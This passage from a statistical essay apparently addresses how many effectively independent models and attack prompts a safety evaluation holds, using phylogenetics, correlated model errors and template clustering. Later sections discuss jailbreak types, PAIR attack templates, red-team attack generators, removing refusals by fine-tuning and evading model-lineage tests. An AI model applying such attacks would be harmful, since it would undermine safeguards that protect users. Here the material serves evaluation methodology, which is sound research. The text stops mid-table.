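Bartoszek's regression effective sample size is based on predicting each species' trait from the traits of all the others. If v is the sum of the shares of variance these predictions leave unexplained, the effective size for n species is 1 + v(n − 1)/n. His other alternative uses the mutual information I, which measures how far the traits' joint distribution departs from independence, and gives an effective size of 1 + (n − 1)/ln(2.718 + I). He describes this use of the logarithm as a temporary choice.

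All three measures equal n when the species are independent. For the tree with k = 3 and s = 0.8, they diverge as the number of descendants grows:

| Models per lineage | Models in all | Mean | Regression | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 3.7 | 7.4 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 300 | 3.7 | 61.4 | 55.8 |

The regression measure keeps growing because a fifth of each model's variance is its own, however many siblings it has. Those deviations are information about the individual models, but they average out in the estimate of μ. For the 49 mammals, Bartoszek reports 6.1 on the mean measure, 9.4 on the regression measure and 14.1 on the mutual-information measure. The mean measure is the relevant one for a claim that a defence works on average in unseen lineages, and quoting 61 for the last row of the table would greatly overstate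 the evidence for that claim.

### What all the holdouts have in common

The calculations so far assume that lineages are independent from the root onwards, but developers may train on much the same web pages or on the outputs of the same teacher model. Suppose such a common factor shifts the defence's effect on every tested model by c. Every result then contains μ + c, and c cancels from the difference between any two results.

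Suppose a common factor added 5 points to each of the 12 falls in the invented data. Without it, every fall would have been 5 points smaller, but the spread within and between families, ρ and the standard error would have been the same. The factor changes only the mean, so no analysis of the 12 results can reveal it.

The common factor is a single branch of the tree, from the root to the point where the lineages split, so Ané's bound applies with k = 1. If that branch accounts for a share g of the variance, the effective number is at most 1/g. If g is 0.2, that limit is 5, even for a thousand developers. The sample gives no estimate of g.

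Whether c counts as an error depends on the claim. If future models will train on the same web pages, μ + c is the quantity the researchers want. But if a detector works only because every tested model has picked up one teacher's way of phrasing refusals, it may fail on a model that never learned from that teacher. To find out, researchers have to test a model they know lacks the common factor, and even then that model may differ from the others in other ways.

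Comparative linguists face the same problem with related languages. Macklin-Cordes and Round (2022), in *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help*, trace the general problem to Francis Galton, who raised it in 1889 about comparisons between cultures. One sample of 50 languages took no more than one from each known family, yet it included Ingassana, Maasai and Songhai, which may all belong to one remote family. Macklin-Cordes and Round also report Dryer's concern that the whole world may effectively be a single linguistic area. A feature found on every continent could then result from ancient contact or descent rather than a general tendency of human language.

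### How far the comparison with species holds

Merging models joins branches that a tree of descent keeps separate. Hybrid species are the biological equivalent, and Morley, Lehmberg and Kong (2026), in *Evaluating Phylogenetic Comparative Methods under Reticulate Evolutionary Scenarios*, generally model a hybrid's trait as a weighted average of its parents' traits. If merged models behave this way, a merge adds no information once both parents are in the sample. For example, a sample might contain three unrelated models and an equal merge of the first two. Counting the merge as a fourth lineage gives an effective number of 4, but the plain average of the four results has an effective number of only 2.9. This is lower than the 3 obtained by leaving the merge out, because including it gives the first two models extra weight. Distillation from a teacher in another family creates a similar link,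 since the student inherits from two lineages.

Morley and colleagues simulated 1,000 histories of ten species with one to three hybridisations each, then analysed the results as if hybridisation had never happened. The average error in the estimated ancestral traits stayed small, but the errors varied more. The analysis also chose the wrong model of evolution in 21% of cases, compared with 7% for histories without hybrids. Errors were largest when a hybrid's trait jumped well outside the range of its parents. A merged model's traits might also jump outside its parents' range, for example if it lost refusals that both parents had.

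Training can also change a trait abruptly, as when a short fine-tune removes a model's refusals. Ané points out that normally distributed jumps at random times can produce the same covariances as gradual drift, so abrupt changes are less of a problem than they seem. A jump in one fine-tune makes it less like its siblings and lowers s, while a jump in the base model is passed on to all its fine-tunes and raises s. Rare, very large jumps are a bigger problem, because three lineages may contain none, and the variance estimated from them would then be too small. *Inferring ancestral states without assuming neutrality or gradualism using a stable model* offers a model based on stable distributions as an alternative to Brownian motion. These distributions can have infinite variance, in which case an effective number defined by variances has no meaning.

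Drift describes models poorly if developers all train towards a similar target. Biologists model a pull towards a target with the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the influence of ancestry fades. For random trees of 15 species, Bartoszek finds that the mean effective sample size rises from 3.9 under pure drift to 7.5 under a strong pull. In the extreme case, a trait responds immediately to current conditions and ancestry stops mattering. Felsenstein doubts that this happens often and asks researchers to state when they assume it. Even if a final round of safety training entirely determined a model's response to a defence, developers who used the same safety data would still produce related models.

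Many models' family trees are also undocumented. According to *PhyloLM* (2024), which infers these trees from models' outputs, only a small minority of new models come with transparent training details. Felsenstein had the same problem with species and suggested comparing pairs that are certainly close relatives, such as two seals, two whales and two bats. The differences within these pairs are independent of each other whatever the rest of the tree looks like, but the method discards at least half the data. With language models, each pair could be two fine-tunes of one base model, one with a particular training step and one without. The comparison would show how the step affects a defence, but not how well the defence works on average in new lineages.

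The exact ceiling of k/s therefore depends on the Brownian model and on a value of s that researchers must estimate for the effect they are studying. Hidden links usually make models more alike, so an effective number based on a documented tree is more likely to be too high than too low. Ané's argument about ancestors holds even if change is abrupt and the tree below the base models is unknown. If all the tested models descend from three base models, with no outside teacher, testing more of them cannot tell us more about base models in general than exact knowledge of those three would.

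## How strongly language models of the same and of different families resemble one another

Calculating a design effect requires a value of ρ, and papers on safety methods rarely report one. Several studies have measured how alike language models are within and between families. Nearly all of them compare errors on test questions, and ρ for raw scores can be very different from ρ for a defence's effects. The measurements are still useful for judging whether a family name groups the right models together.

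### Agreement on wrong answers

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. They used answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and from 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, Stanford's leaderboard.

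When both models in a pair got a Hugging Face question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average. Most of these questions have ten options, and random choice among the wrong ones would give 12.7%. On HELM, where every question has three wrong options, the average was 60%, against 33% by chance. All the Hugging Face pairs and 97.5% of the HELM pairs agreed more often than chance.

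Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer raised agreement by 0.066 and sharing a base architecture raised it by 0.076. These increases are small compared with the agreement between unrelated models. For two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures, the regression predicts agreement of about 0.40, which is 0.27 above chance. Sharing both a developer and an architecture adds 0.14.

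More accurate models also make more similar mistakes, even across developers. According to the regression's coefficients, two models on HELM that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average have an agreement rate 0.135 higher than two average models. Sharing a developer raises the rate by only 0.022. If this pattern continues as models improve, future families will be less independent of one another than today's.

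Part of the agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. If one wrong option is tempting and the others are absurd, models with nothing in common will make the same mistake. The measure can't separate this from the effect of shared training data, which the previous section described as an influence common to all holdouts.

A few pairs of models are so similar that a common origin seems likely. When Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision and Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as one would expect if Meta built the vision model from the language model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 matched even more often, 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. Both models were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and they gave different wrong answers on only about four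 of those.

In an exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models also picked the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, at least for the two smaller of the three model sizes compared.

A hiring simulation shows how resemblance between models can reduce the number that are effectively independent. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate the fit between résumés and job descriptions, and assumed that every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected from five or six independent firms. Shared error explains only part of this gap, because some firms drew the same model and the models may have been right to agree about weak applicants.

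Shared errors can also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, they overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same developer. Many safety studies use a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. The grading model's mistakes could favour a whole family of holdouts at once, and testing more members of that family would not average them out.

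### Two effective numbers from one set of correlations

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 20,001 questions from the VQAv2 benchmark. The models came from eight families. Five were Qwen2.5-VL models, five other families had two models each, and the remaining two families had one each. The correlation between two models' scores across questions averaged 0.67 for models from the same family and 0.53 for models from different families.

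Bugaud summarises these correlations with a participation ratio of 2.86. To calculate it, one writes the correlations between all pairs of models in a square table, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λ_N, give the amounts of variance that lie along N uncorrelated patterns of error. The participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The effective number of models ranges from 1, if a single pattern accounts for all the variance, to N, if the models are uncorrelated (all the eigenvalues are then equal). In Bugaud's data, the largest pattern accounts for 58%. For a table of correlations, the formula simplifies to N² divided by the sum of all the squared correlations. Using the two family averages in this formula gives about 2.9, close to the reported figure.

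The design effect uses the correlations themselves, while the participation ratio uses their squares. The 17 models form 15 pairs within families and 121 between them, so the average correlation is 0.545. The effective number of models is 17/(1 + 16 × 0.545), or about 1.75. Squaring a correlation between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so the participation ratio is higher than the design-effect count whenever all the correlations are positive. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the participation ratio approaches 4 and the design-effect count approaches 2 as more models are added.

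The participation ratio indicates how many distinct patterns of error a set of models contains, which is useful for choosing models to combine. The design-effect count indicates how much averaging over the models reduces the variance, so it is the right count when a paper reports a mean over its holdouts. Bugaud cites Kish's textbook for the claim that the 17 models have the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters, but Kish's formula gives 1.75.

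Bugaud also measured how much a vote gains from including more than one model per family. On VQAv2, a weighted vote of all 17 models was right 86.70% of the time, and a vote of the best model from each family was right 86.63% of the time. The two votes tied on the GQA benchmark. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, dropping the nine extra models lowered accuracy by 0.74 percentage points.

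### Separating family resemblance from hard questions

Much of the 0.53 correlation between families could come from questions that are hard for every model, as in the earlier example of two otherwise unrelated models. To measure how much families matter, we have to remove the part of the correlation that comes from this shared difficulty.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, use a model that does this. It divides the variation in a score into a part common to all models, a part common to the family and a part specific to the model. If the correlation is w within families and b between them, these parts make up shares b, w − b and 1 − w of the variance. The common part cancels when one compares two models on the same questions. Without it, the correlation between members of a family is

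(w − b) / (1 − b)

Yang and Chen measured w and b on an earlier version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 395 models and 28,659 questions from six benchmarks. In 12 families of three to eight models, the average correlation within a family ranged from 0.658 to 0.855, with a median of 0.707. The average correlation between models from different developers was 0.500. They also re-analysed the data of Kim and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for each pair of correlations.

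| Data | Same family (w) | Different families (b) | Without the common part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugaud, VQAv2 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Bugaud, TextVQA | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Bugaud, GQA | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Yang and Chen, leaderboard scores | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.41 |
| Yang and Chen, data of Kim and colleagues | 0.778 | 0.475 | 0.58 |

Family membership therefore accounts for between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the variation that remains after removing the part common to all models. For Bugaud's 17 models on VQAv2, a ρ of 0.30 gives an effective number of about 11, compared with 1.75 from the unadjusted correlations. The figure of 1.75 applies when the question is drawn at random, so that its difficulty counts as variation, and the figure of 11 applies when models are compared on a fixed question.

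These shares depend on which models are compared. When Yang and Chen matched models from different developers on accuracy, the correlation between them rose to 0.601, which would lower the share in the fourth row from 0.41 to 0.27. The correlation within families also varies. A wider survey covered 45 families, defined by the base model that each submitter declared. The middle half of these families had average correlations between 0.59 and 0.80, and 17 families contained at least one pair of models with a correlation below 0.56.

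The correlation between the same models can change greatly depending on how their scores are combined. Yang and Chen fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model in five ways and tested the resulting models on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics questions. The correlation between the five models was about 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but 0.46 for the plain average of the two benchmark scores, the method some leaderboards use to rank models.

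The difference arises because GSM8K has fewer questions than MMLU, so its score is noisier and contributes 91% of the variance of the average. The five models' scores had a correlation of only 0.40 on GSM8K, compared with 0.94 on MMLU. These figures describe how the scores would move together if the benchmarks contained different but similar questions. When Yang and Chen instead supposed that MMLU covered different subjects, the correlation of the average rose to 0.92.

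The type of training also affects how similar models are. Models that Yang and Chen fine-tuned on example answers had median correlations of 0.42 to 0.58 on the average score. For models trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, the median was 0.81, because this training changed the base model less. Holdouts made by lightly training one base model will therefore be more alike than those made by heavier fine-tuning.

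Yang and Chen needed these correlations to study what happens when a developer tests many variants of a model in private and publishes only the best score, which is then partly luck. Similar variants offer fewer chances of a lucky score than independent ones. In their scenarios, choosing the best of 27 related variants calls for the same correction as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent ones. This is another kind of effective number, because it concerns the highest score instead of the average.

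### When different families make the same errors

Choosing models from several families does not always make their errors less alike. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave four models 300 claims with fixed evidence. Each model had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient. The models were two sizes of Qwen 3.5 (9B and 27B parameters), Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B.

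They measured shared errors by error consistency. This measure takes the share of claims on which two models are both right or both wrong, subtracts the share expected from their accuracies alone, and divides the result by one minus the expected share. A value of 0 means the models' errors coincide as often as expected from their accuracies, and 1 means the models err on the same claims.

The larger Qwen model and Gemma had an error consistency of 0.78, the highest for any two different models. They were both right or both wrong on about 89% of the claims, compared with about half expected from their accuracies alone. The two Qwen models had an error consistency of 0.52, the same as the average for the five pairs from different families.

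Similar caution in the larger Qwen model and Gemma seems to explain the result. The larger Qwen model labeled the evidence insufficient for 151 of the 300 claims, and the smaller one for 93. One claim named two men sentenced to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, but the evidence described the crime and the sentence without naming them. The smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, while the larger one and Gemma labeled the evidence insufficient.

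Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a procedure in which some models propose quotations as evidence and another, the auditor, decides what each quotation shows. They expected an auditor from another family to share fewer of the larger Qwen model's errors. On claims that this model had misjudged, 32 of the 59 verdicts the procedure reached with Gemma as auditor were wrong (54%), compared with 24 of 52 (46%) with the larger Qwen model itself as auditor. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that changing families helped.

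The study tested four models, only two of them from the same family, so it can't show that families don't matter in general. The researchers had also developed the prompt with the smaller Qwen model, and they suggest that another prompt might narrow the gap between the two sizes. But the result does show that models from different developers can share a tendency such as caution. Refusing a harmful request may depend on a similar tendency, so models from different families could respond alike to a defence.

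### Detecting undocumented relatives

There are several methods for inferring the ancestry of undocumented models, and the most conclusive ones compare weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two models began from separate random weights.

The main test relies on the fact that reordering a network's hidden units does not change what the network computes. The order comes from the random starting weights, and fine-tuning largely preserves it. The test matches each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether matched units are in the same positions. If the two models had separate starting weights, the positions agree only by chance, so the test gives an exact p-value.

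Among 21 models with the architecture of Llama 7B, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which its developers made by training Llama 2 on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text). Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu 70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Meta's Llama 2 70B. The p-value was too small for the computer to represent. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B share a developer and a brand name, but the p-value for that pair was 0.57, which gives no sign of common starting weights.

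An adversary can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units. A second test withstands shuffling and works across architectures, though its p-values are not exact. Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers Meta had taken from Llama 3.1 8B to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

Tests that compare models' weights can miss relationships that matter for holdouts. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data, from different starting weights and in a different order, and the tests correctly treated them as independent. Two such models could still respond almost identically to a defence. The tests also treat a model distilled from another's outputs as independent if it had its own starting weights. A large p-value therefore does not show that two models provide separate evidence, although a small one does show a common origin.

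Outsiders can't run these tests on closed models because the developers keep the weights private, so they can only compare outputs. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 305 open models the same 600 prompts. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then joined each model's lists and compressed the result into a short description of its behaviour. They built a family tree from the distances between these descriptions.

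Wu and colleagues checked the method on 83 pairs of models with a documented relationship and 83 random pairs. A classifier trained on most of the pairs sorted the rest correctly more than 90% of the time. The method also suggested origins for models whose documentation is vague about them, placing Vicuna 7B v1.1 close to the original Llama models and Orca 2 13B close to the Llama chat models. The weight tests indirectly support the Vicuna placement, since Zhu and colleagues found no sign that this model came from Llama 2.

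Some comparisons of outputs work less well. Zhu and colleagues found that comparing the probabilities models assign to the next token was unreliable. By that measure, Code Llama, which descends from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than two independently trained models were.

The method of Wu and colleagues needs only text, so it could be used on closed models, but they tested it only on open ones. It could show that two closed models behave alike, but not whether one descends from the other or learned from its outputs, or whether the two had similar training data. A tree-building algorithm also places every model on the tree, even if some share no ancestor. The distances are hard to convert into the branch lengths of the previous section, because fine-tuning a Llama 3 model on ten mathematics examples moved it 0.69 units, while using 10,000 examples moved it only 0.80.

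A strong resemblance between models is a reason for caution when counting holdouts, whatever its cause. Text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, for example, gave nearly identical wrong answers on about 3,100 questions. How the two models are related can't be determined from these answers, but a study that used both should still treat them as one cluster unless it finds that a defence affects them differently.

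### How well the family name works

In all the data in the table above, models from the same family are more alike on average than models from different families. Documented parent–child links between models also help predict their benchmark scores. When Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) added these links to their predictions in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, the correlation between predicted and actual scores rose by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

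A shared family name is weaker evidence that two particular models are alike. Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 appear to have started from separate weights, and the two Qwen sizes made fairly different errors in fact-checking. Bugaud also had an algorithm sort the 17 vision-language models into eight groups by their errors alone. The groups only partly matched the named families, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is a chance match and 1 is a perfect match. The two InternVL models were among the hardest to separate from other families. On VQAv2, the older one answered 77.5% of questions correctly and the newer one 60.6%.

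Different names are weak evidence that two models are independent. Miqu descends from a competitor's model, and Gemma shared more errors with the larger Qwen model than the smaller Qwen model did. Wu and colleagues tested a rule that predicts two models are related whenever the same organisation released both. About 76% of the pairs it picked out were related, but it found only 33% of the related pairs. Many fine-tuned models come from someone other than the base model's developer. The 76% figure comes from a sample in which half the pairs were related, and it would be lower if related pairs were rarer.

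Researchers should therefore group holdouts by base model where they know it, not by publisher. They should split a family only if the effects themselves provide evidence for it, not because its members seem different. It is also worth repeating the analysis after merging groups whose models have similar ability or give nearly the same answers. If the result holds only when two such groups are kept separate, it relies on the assumption that they are independent, which their different names can't establish.

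### From errors to effects

The studies above measured answers, verdicts and benchmark scores, but none measured how much a safety method's effect varies from one model to another. If a defence's effects had the same family share (ρ) as the errors in the table, between 0.24 and 0.58, the 12 holdouts in the invented data set would be equivalent to about four to seven independent ones. The invented effects had a ρ of 0.94, which made the 12 holdouts equivalent to about three.

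Effects can be more or less clustered than raw scores, for the reasons given with the design effect. A study covered under leave-one-family-out analysis found that 74% of the variance was between backbones (the underlying models), which is more than any family share in the table. Someone evaluating a new defence can use the range of 0.24 to 0.58 to plan how many families to test, but an estimate from the defence's own effects is better once there are results for several models in each family.

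## Held-out tasks and attacks that share a source

Researchers usually test a safety method on a handful of models but on hundreds or thousands of tasks or attack prompts. Many of these may come from a few templates, repositories or generators. The design effect then applies with sources in place of families. Measured values of ρ range from about 0.04 to about 0.9, so the number of tasks or prompts alone is a poor measure of how much evidence they provide.

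### One hundred problems from ten templates

GSM-Symbolic is a school mathematics test made from templates, each a single question with changeable names and numbers. Qiu (2026, *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*) used it to measure how the precision of a score changes when the number of templates falls but the number of problems stays at 100.

A small mathematics model first made 64 attempts at every problem in a pool of 250 templates with 20 variants each. Qiu then drew 1,000 test sets of each design from the pool, with a fixed mix of three difficulty levels, and recorded the standard deviation of the score across the sets. Qiu also checked how often the ordinary 95% interval, which treats the problems as independent, contained the score for the whole pool. The last column of the table is 100 divided by the design effect at ρ = 0.74, the value Qiu estimated from a pilot sample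 of the questions.

| Test set of 100 problems | Standard deviation (points) | Coverage of the ordinary 95% interval | Effective number of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.65 | 99% | 100 |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.88 | 92% | 57 |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.62 | 69% | 25 |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.24 | 51% | 13 |

The ordinary interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row because its formula does not account for the templates. With ten templates, it excludes the true score about half the time. More variants would hardly help, since a model that solves one variant of a template usually solves the others. At ρ = 0.74, doubling the variants from five to ten per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%. Unlimited variants of ten templates would give no more precision than 10/0.74 = 13.5 independent problems.

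Qiu warns that differences of ten points or more between two models can be noise when a test set has only ten templates. This is right if each model is tested on a different set, but much of the noise cancels when both are tested on the same one, as it did when Żatuchin compared models on the same questions.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) found even stronger clustering in *DiagnosticIQ*, a set of 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance generated from 118 rules written by engineers. They estimate that the questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones (ρ ≈ 0.90). The three best language models scored within one point of each other, and statistical tests that accounted for the shared rules could not distinguish them.

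### Sampling from a small pool

The usual design effect doesn't fully explain Qiu's results. With ρ = 0.74 and ten variants per template, it predicts a standard deviation √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.77 times as large as with 100 templates. On questions Qiu had kept out of the pilot, the standard deviation was 3.52 times as large.

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of sources, but Qiu's pool was small. Suppose we draw t of the T sources in a pool, and then V of the N problems in each. The variance of the average score is

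(1 − t/T) × σ_b²/t + (1 − V/N) × σ_w²/(tV) + σ_a²/(tV)

Here σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_w² is the variance between problems from one source, and σ_a² is the noise from making a limited number of attempts at each problem. The factor 1 − t/T is the finite-pool correction for sources. It plays the same role as 1 − q in Abadie and colleagues' formula, and it is zero if we draw every source.

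In the part of the pool that Qiu used for checking, the 100-template design took 30 of the 40 templates at one difficulty level, so the correction cuts its between-source variance at that level to a quarter. The ten-template design took only three of those 40, so its variance hardly shrinks. Applying the correction at each difficulty level gives a predicted ratio of 3.49, close to the 3.52 that Qiu measured.

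As with 1 − q, the correction applies to a confidence interval for the average over the pool, but not to one for templates not yet written. Qiu advises widening the ordinary interval by the textbook factor, which is 2.8 for ten templates with ten variants each, instead of by the ratio of 3.5. The ratio is larger only because it compares the concentrated design with one that had used up much of the pool. On the designs with several variants per template, widening by the textbook factor restored coverage to between 93% and 98%.

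The same adjustment failed when Qiu applied it to a different score, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. The widened interval covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Safety tests often count an attack as successful if any of several attempts works, so a correction that is accurate for single attempts may be too small for those tests.

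### Repositories and a borrowed ρ

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source repositories. Qiu used the public results of 129 AI systems on these tasks to simulate smaller tests of 40 tasks. The standard deviation of the score was 7.1 points for 40 tasks picked at random and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Across the systems Qiu used for checking, the median increase was a factor of 1.25, so 40 tasks from two repositories give about as precise a score as 26 random ones (40/1.25²).

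The loss is modest because ρ is only about 0.04. A repository contains both easy and hard tasks, whereas the variants of one mathematics template are nearly the same problem. The median ρ fell to 0.012 once Qiu adjusted for how often other systems solved each task, so much of the remaining similarity within a repository is in difficulty. Even so, when all 40 tasks came from one repository, the ordinary 95% interval covered the true score only 83% of the time.

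Spreading the tasks over eight repositories, five from each, gave a slightly smaller standard deviation than picking 40 at random. Only ten repositories have five or more tasks, so taking eight of them removes four fifths of the variance between repositories. But drawing repositories with equal probability gives small ones more weight than they have in the full benchmark, which lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. The mean over models differs from the mean of the family means for the same reason.

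A team can plan a test like this using an estimate of ρ from earlier systems' results. Qiu estimated the variances from ten randomly chosen systems and predicted how much the standard deviation would grow for the other 119. For designs with two or more repositories, the typical prediction was within 3% of the median increase. With two repositories, the error usually lay between −7% and +18%, depending on which ten systems were used, and predictions based on three systems were nearly as accurate.

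A borrowed ρ is less reliable for any particular system. Across the 129 systems, most values of ρ lay between 0.007 and 0.073. For the middle half of the systems, the 40 tasks from two repositories were worth between about 21 and 31 random ones. Qiu therefore recommends planning with the borrowed value, then re-estimating ρ from the new system's results. Many of the 129 systems also share a base model or other software, so predicting one from another may be easier than predicting a truly new system. These results also don't justify using a ρ from one benchmark on another.

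If no earlier results exist, the team has to run a pilot. Qiu's pilot on GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 needed for one full test of 100 problems. Such a pilot is worthwhile only if the team will reuse the estimate in many tests. All of these values describe raw scores, not the effects of a defence.

### Choosing the right groups

Tasks can have more than one layer of sources. Qiu's 250 templates adapt 100 original questions to three difficulty levels. Qiu's first analysis split the templates into a pilot set and a held-out set separately within each difficulty level. No template appeared in both sets, but nearly all original questions in the pilot set also appeared in the held-out set in an easier or harder version.

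Qiu then repeated the analysis with all versions of a question kept on the same side. The results for single attempts hardly changed. For the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, the estimate of ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and coverage with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. The leak may have made the correction look better than it was. However, the cleaner pilot also had fewer distinct questions (15 instead of about 35), which could explain part of the change. Held-out attack prompts can have the same fault. If developers build both the development set and the held-out set by rewriting the same list of harmful requests, they should keep all versions of a request in the same set.

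The design effect can also fit well when tasks are grouped by something other than source, so a good fit does not prove that tasks share sources. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, has no source labels. Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty into 35 groups and drew test sets containing every problem from 12 of them. With an estimated ρ of 0.40, the design effect predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14. The measured factor was 2.87, and widening the ordinary interval raised its coverage from 58% to 95%.

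The extra variation in these figures came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulty levels, so it isn't evidence of shared sources. When Qiu kept the mix the same in every test set, the ordinary interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The design effect applies whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, whatever the reason. Someone who wants to know whether jailbreak templates matter should therefore compare them on the same harmful requests. Otherwise, a template that was paired with milder requests could appear to be a different kind of attack.

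### When two attacks are of the same type

Researchers commonly classify jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, by how they work. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme with four families, eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms, and assigns each attack to its dominant mechanism. The classification doesn't depend on the harm a prompt asks for. Two prompts that place different harmful requests in the same kind of fictional story are therefore the same type of attack, while two prompts that make the same request are different types if one uses a story and the other disguises the request with a code.

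Each prompt in this benchmark therefore belongs to two clusters, one of prompts made from the same request and one of prompts made with the same attack. Maple and colleagues started from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and transformed them with known jailbreak techniques. Their reported results cover 11 attacks. More requests would make a claim about other harmful requests more precise, but only more attack types can support a claim about types the benchmark lacks. Maple and colleagues withheld the detailed results for individual systems because they could not yet give adequate margins of error. One difficulty they mention is the repeated use of a small set of requests.

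Prompts of one type try to exploit the same weakness, so their outcomes tend to be correlated, though not perfectly. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, a 2026 position paper, reports tests of PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes and revises prompts aimed at another. The tests used three templates for the attacking model's instructions. Against Mistral 7B, the best template succeeded on 69% of the harmful requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A test with only the best template would have missed the other 19% of requests, so further templates of a known type can still add information.

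The source of a set of attacks can also be a collection or a program. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) treats each data set of attack prompts as one source. This grouping makes sense if prompts in one data set share an author, a format or a method of collection. If it is unclear which grouping matters most, an analyst can calculate the interval under each and report the widest.

Attacks from one generator can become more alike as the generator improves. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it only for success. Tava measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between attacks written for the same harmful request. By the end of three training runs, diversity had dropped to about 62% of its initial value. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from almost zero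 to between 58% and 85%.

A generator trained in this way is not rewarded for exploring other weaknesses once it finds one that works. At the end of one run, a single attack type accounted for 79% of the successful attacks, while in another run the most common type accounted for only 32%. These shares are approximate because the type labels came from an automatic comparison with short descriptions. If a developer fixes the weakness behind the 79%, that fix may stop most of the generator's attacks, and a thousand blocked prompts would then mostly test the same fix repeatedly.

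### No failures in 300 prompts

When a test finds no failures, the usual standard error is zero and useless. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) instead uses a standard upper bound on the failure rate. If each prompt independently gets past the defence with probability p, the chance of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. With 300 prompts, the bound is about 1%.

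Kaur points out that test prompts usually come from a limited number of templates and families of paraphrases. Kaur uses an illustrative ρ of 0.1, which gives a design effect of 1.9 for ten prompts per template and 3.4 for 25. If the 300 prompts came from 12 templates with 25 prompts each, the effective number would be about 88 (300/3.4), and the bound would rise from 1% to about 3.4% (3/88).

This substitution is only approximate, as Kaur notes. The design effect describes the variance of an average, but the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, and clustering affects the two differently. A template that produces ten failures adds far more to the variance than one that produces a single failure, but either is enough to rule out a result of zero failures.

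Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. For ρ = 0.1, the chance that one template produces no failures in 25 prompts is

(1 − 9p/9) × (1 − 9p/10) × … × (1 − 9p/33)

The first factor is 1 − p, the chance that the defence stops the first prompt. Each further prompt it stops suggests that the template is weak, so the chance that the defence fails on the next one falls, to about a quarter of p by the 25th prompt. Raising the product of the factors to the 12th power gives the chance of no failures across all 12 templates. Setting that equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 2.0%, well below the 3.4% from the effective number.

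Other distributions with the same ρ give different bounds. If about 23% of templates each succeed on 13% of prompts and the rest never succeed, ρ is also 0.1, but the bound is about 2.9%.

| Assumption about the 12 templates | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
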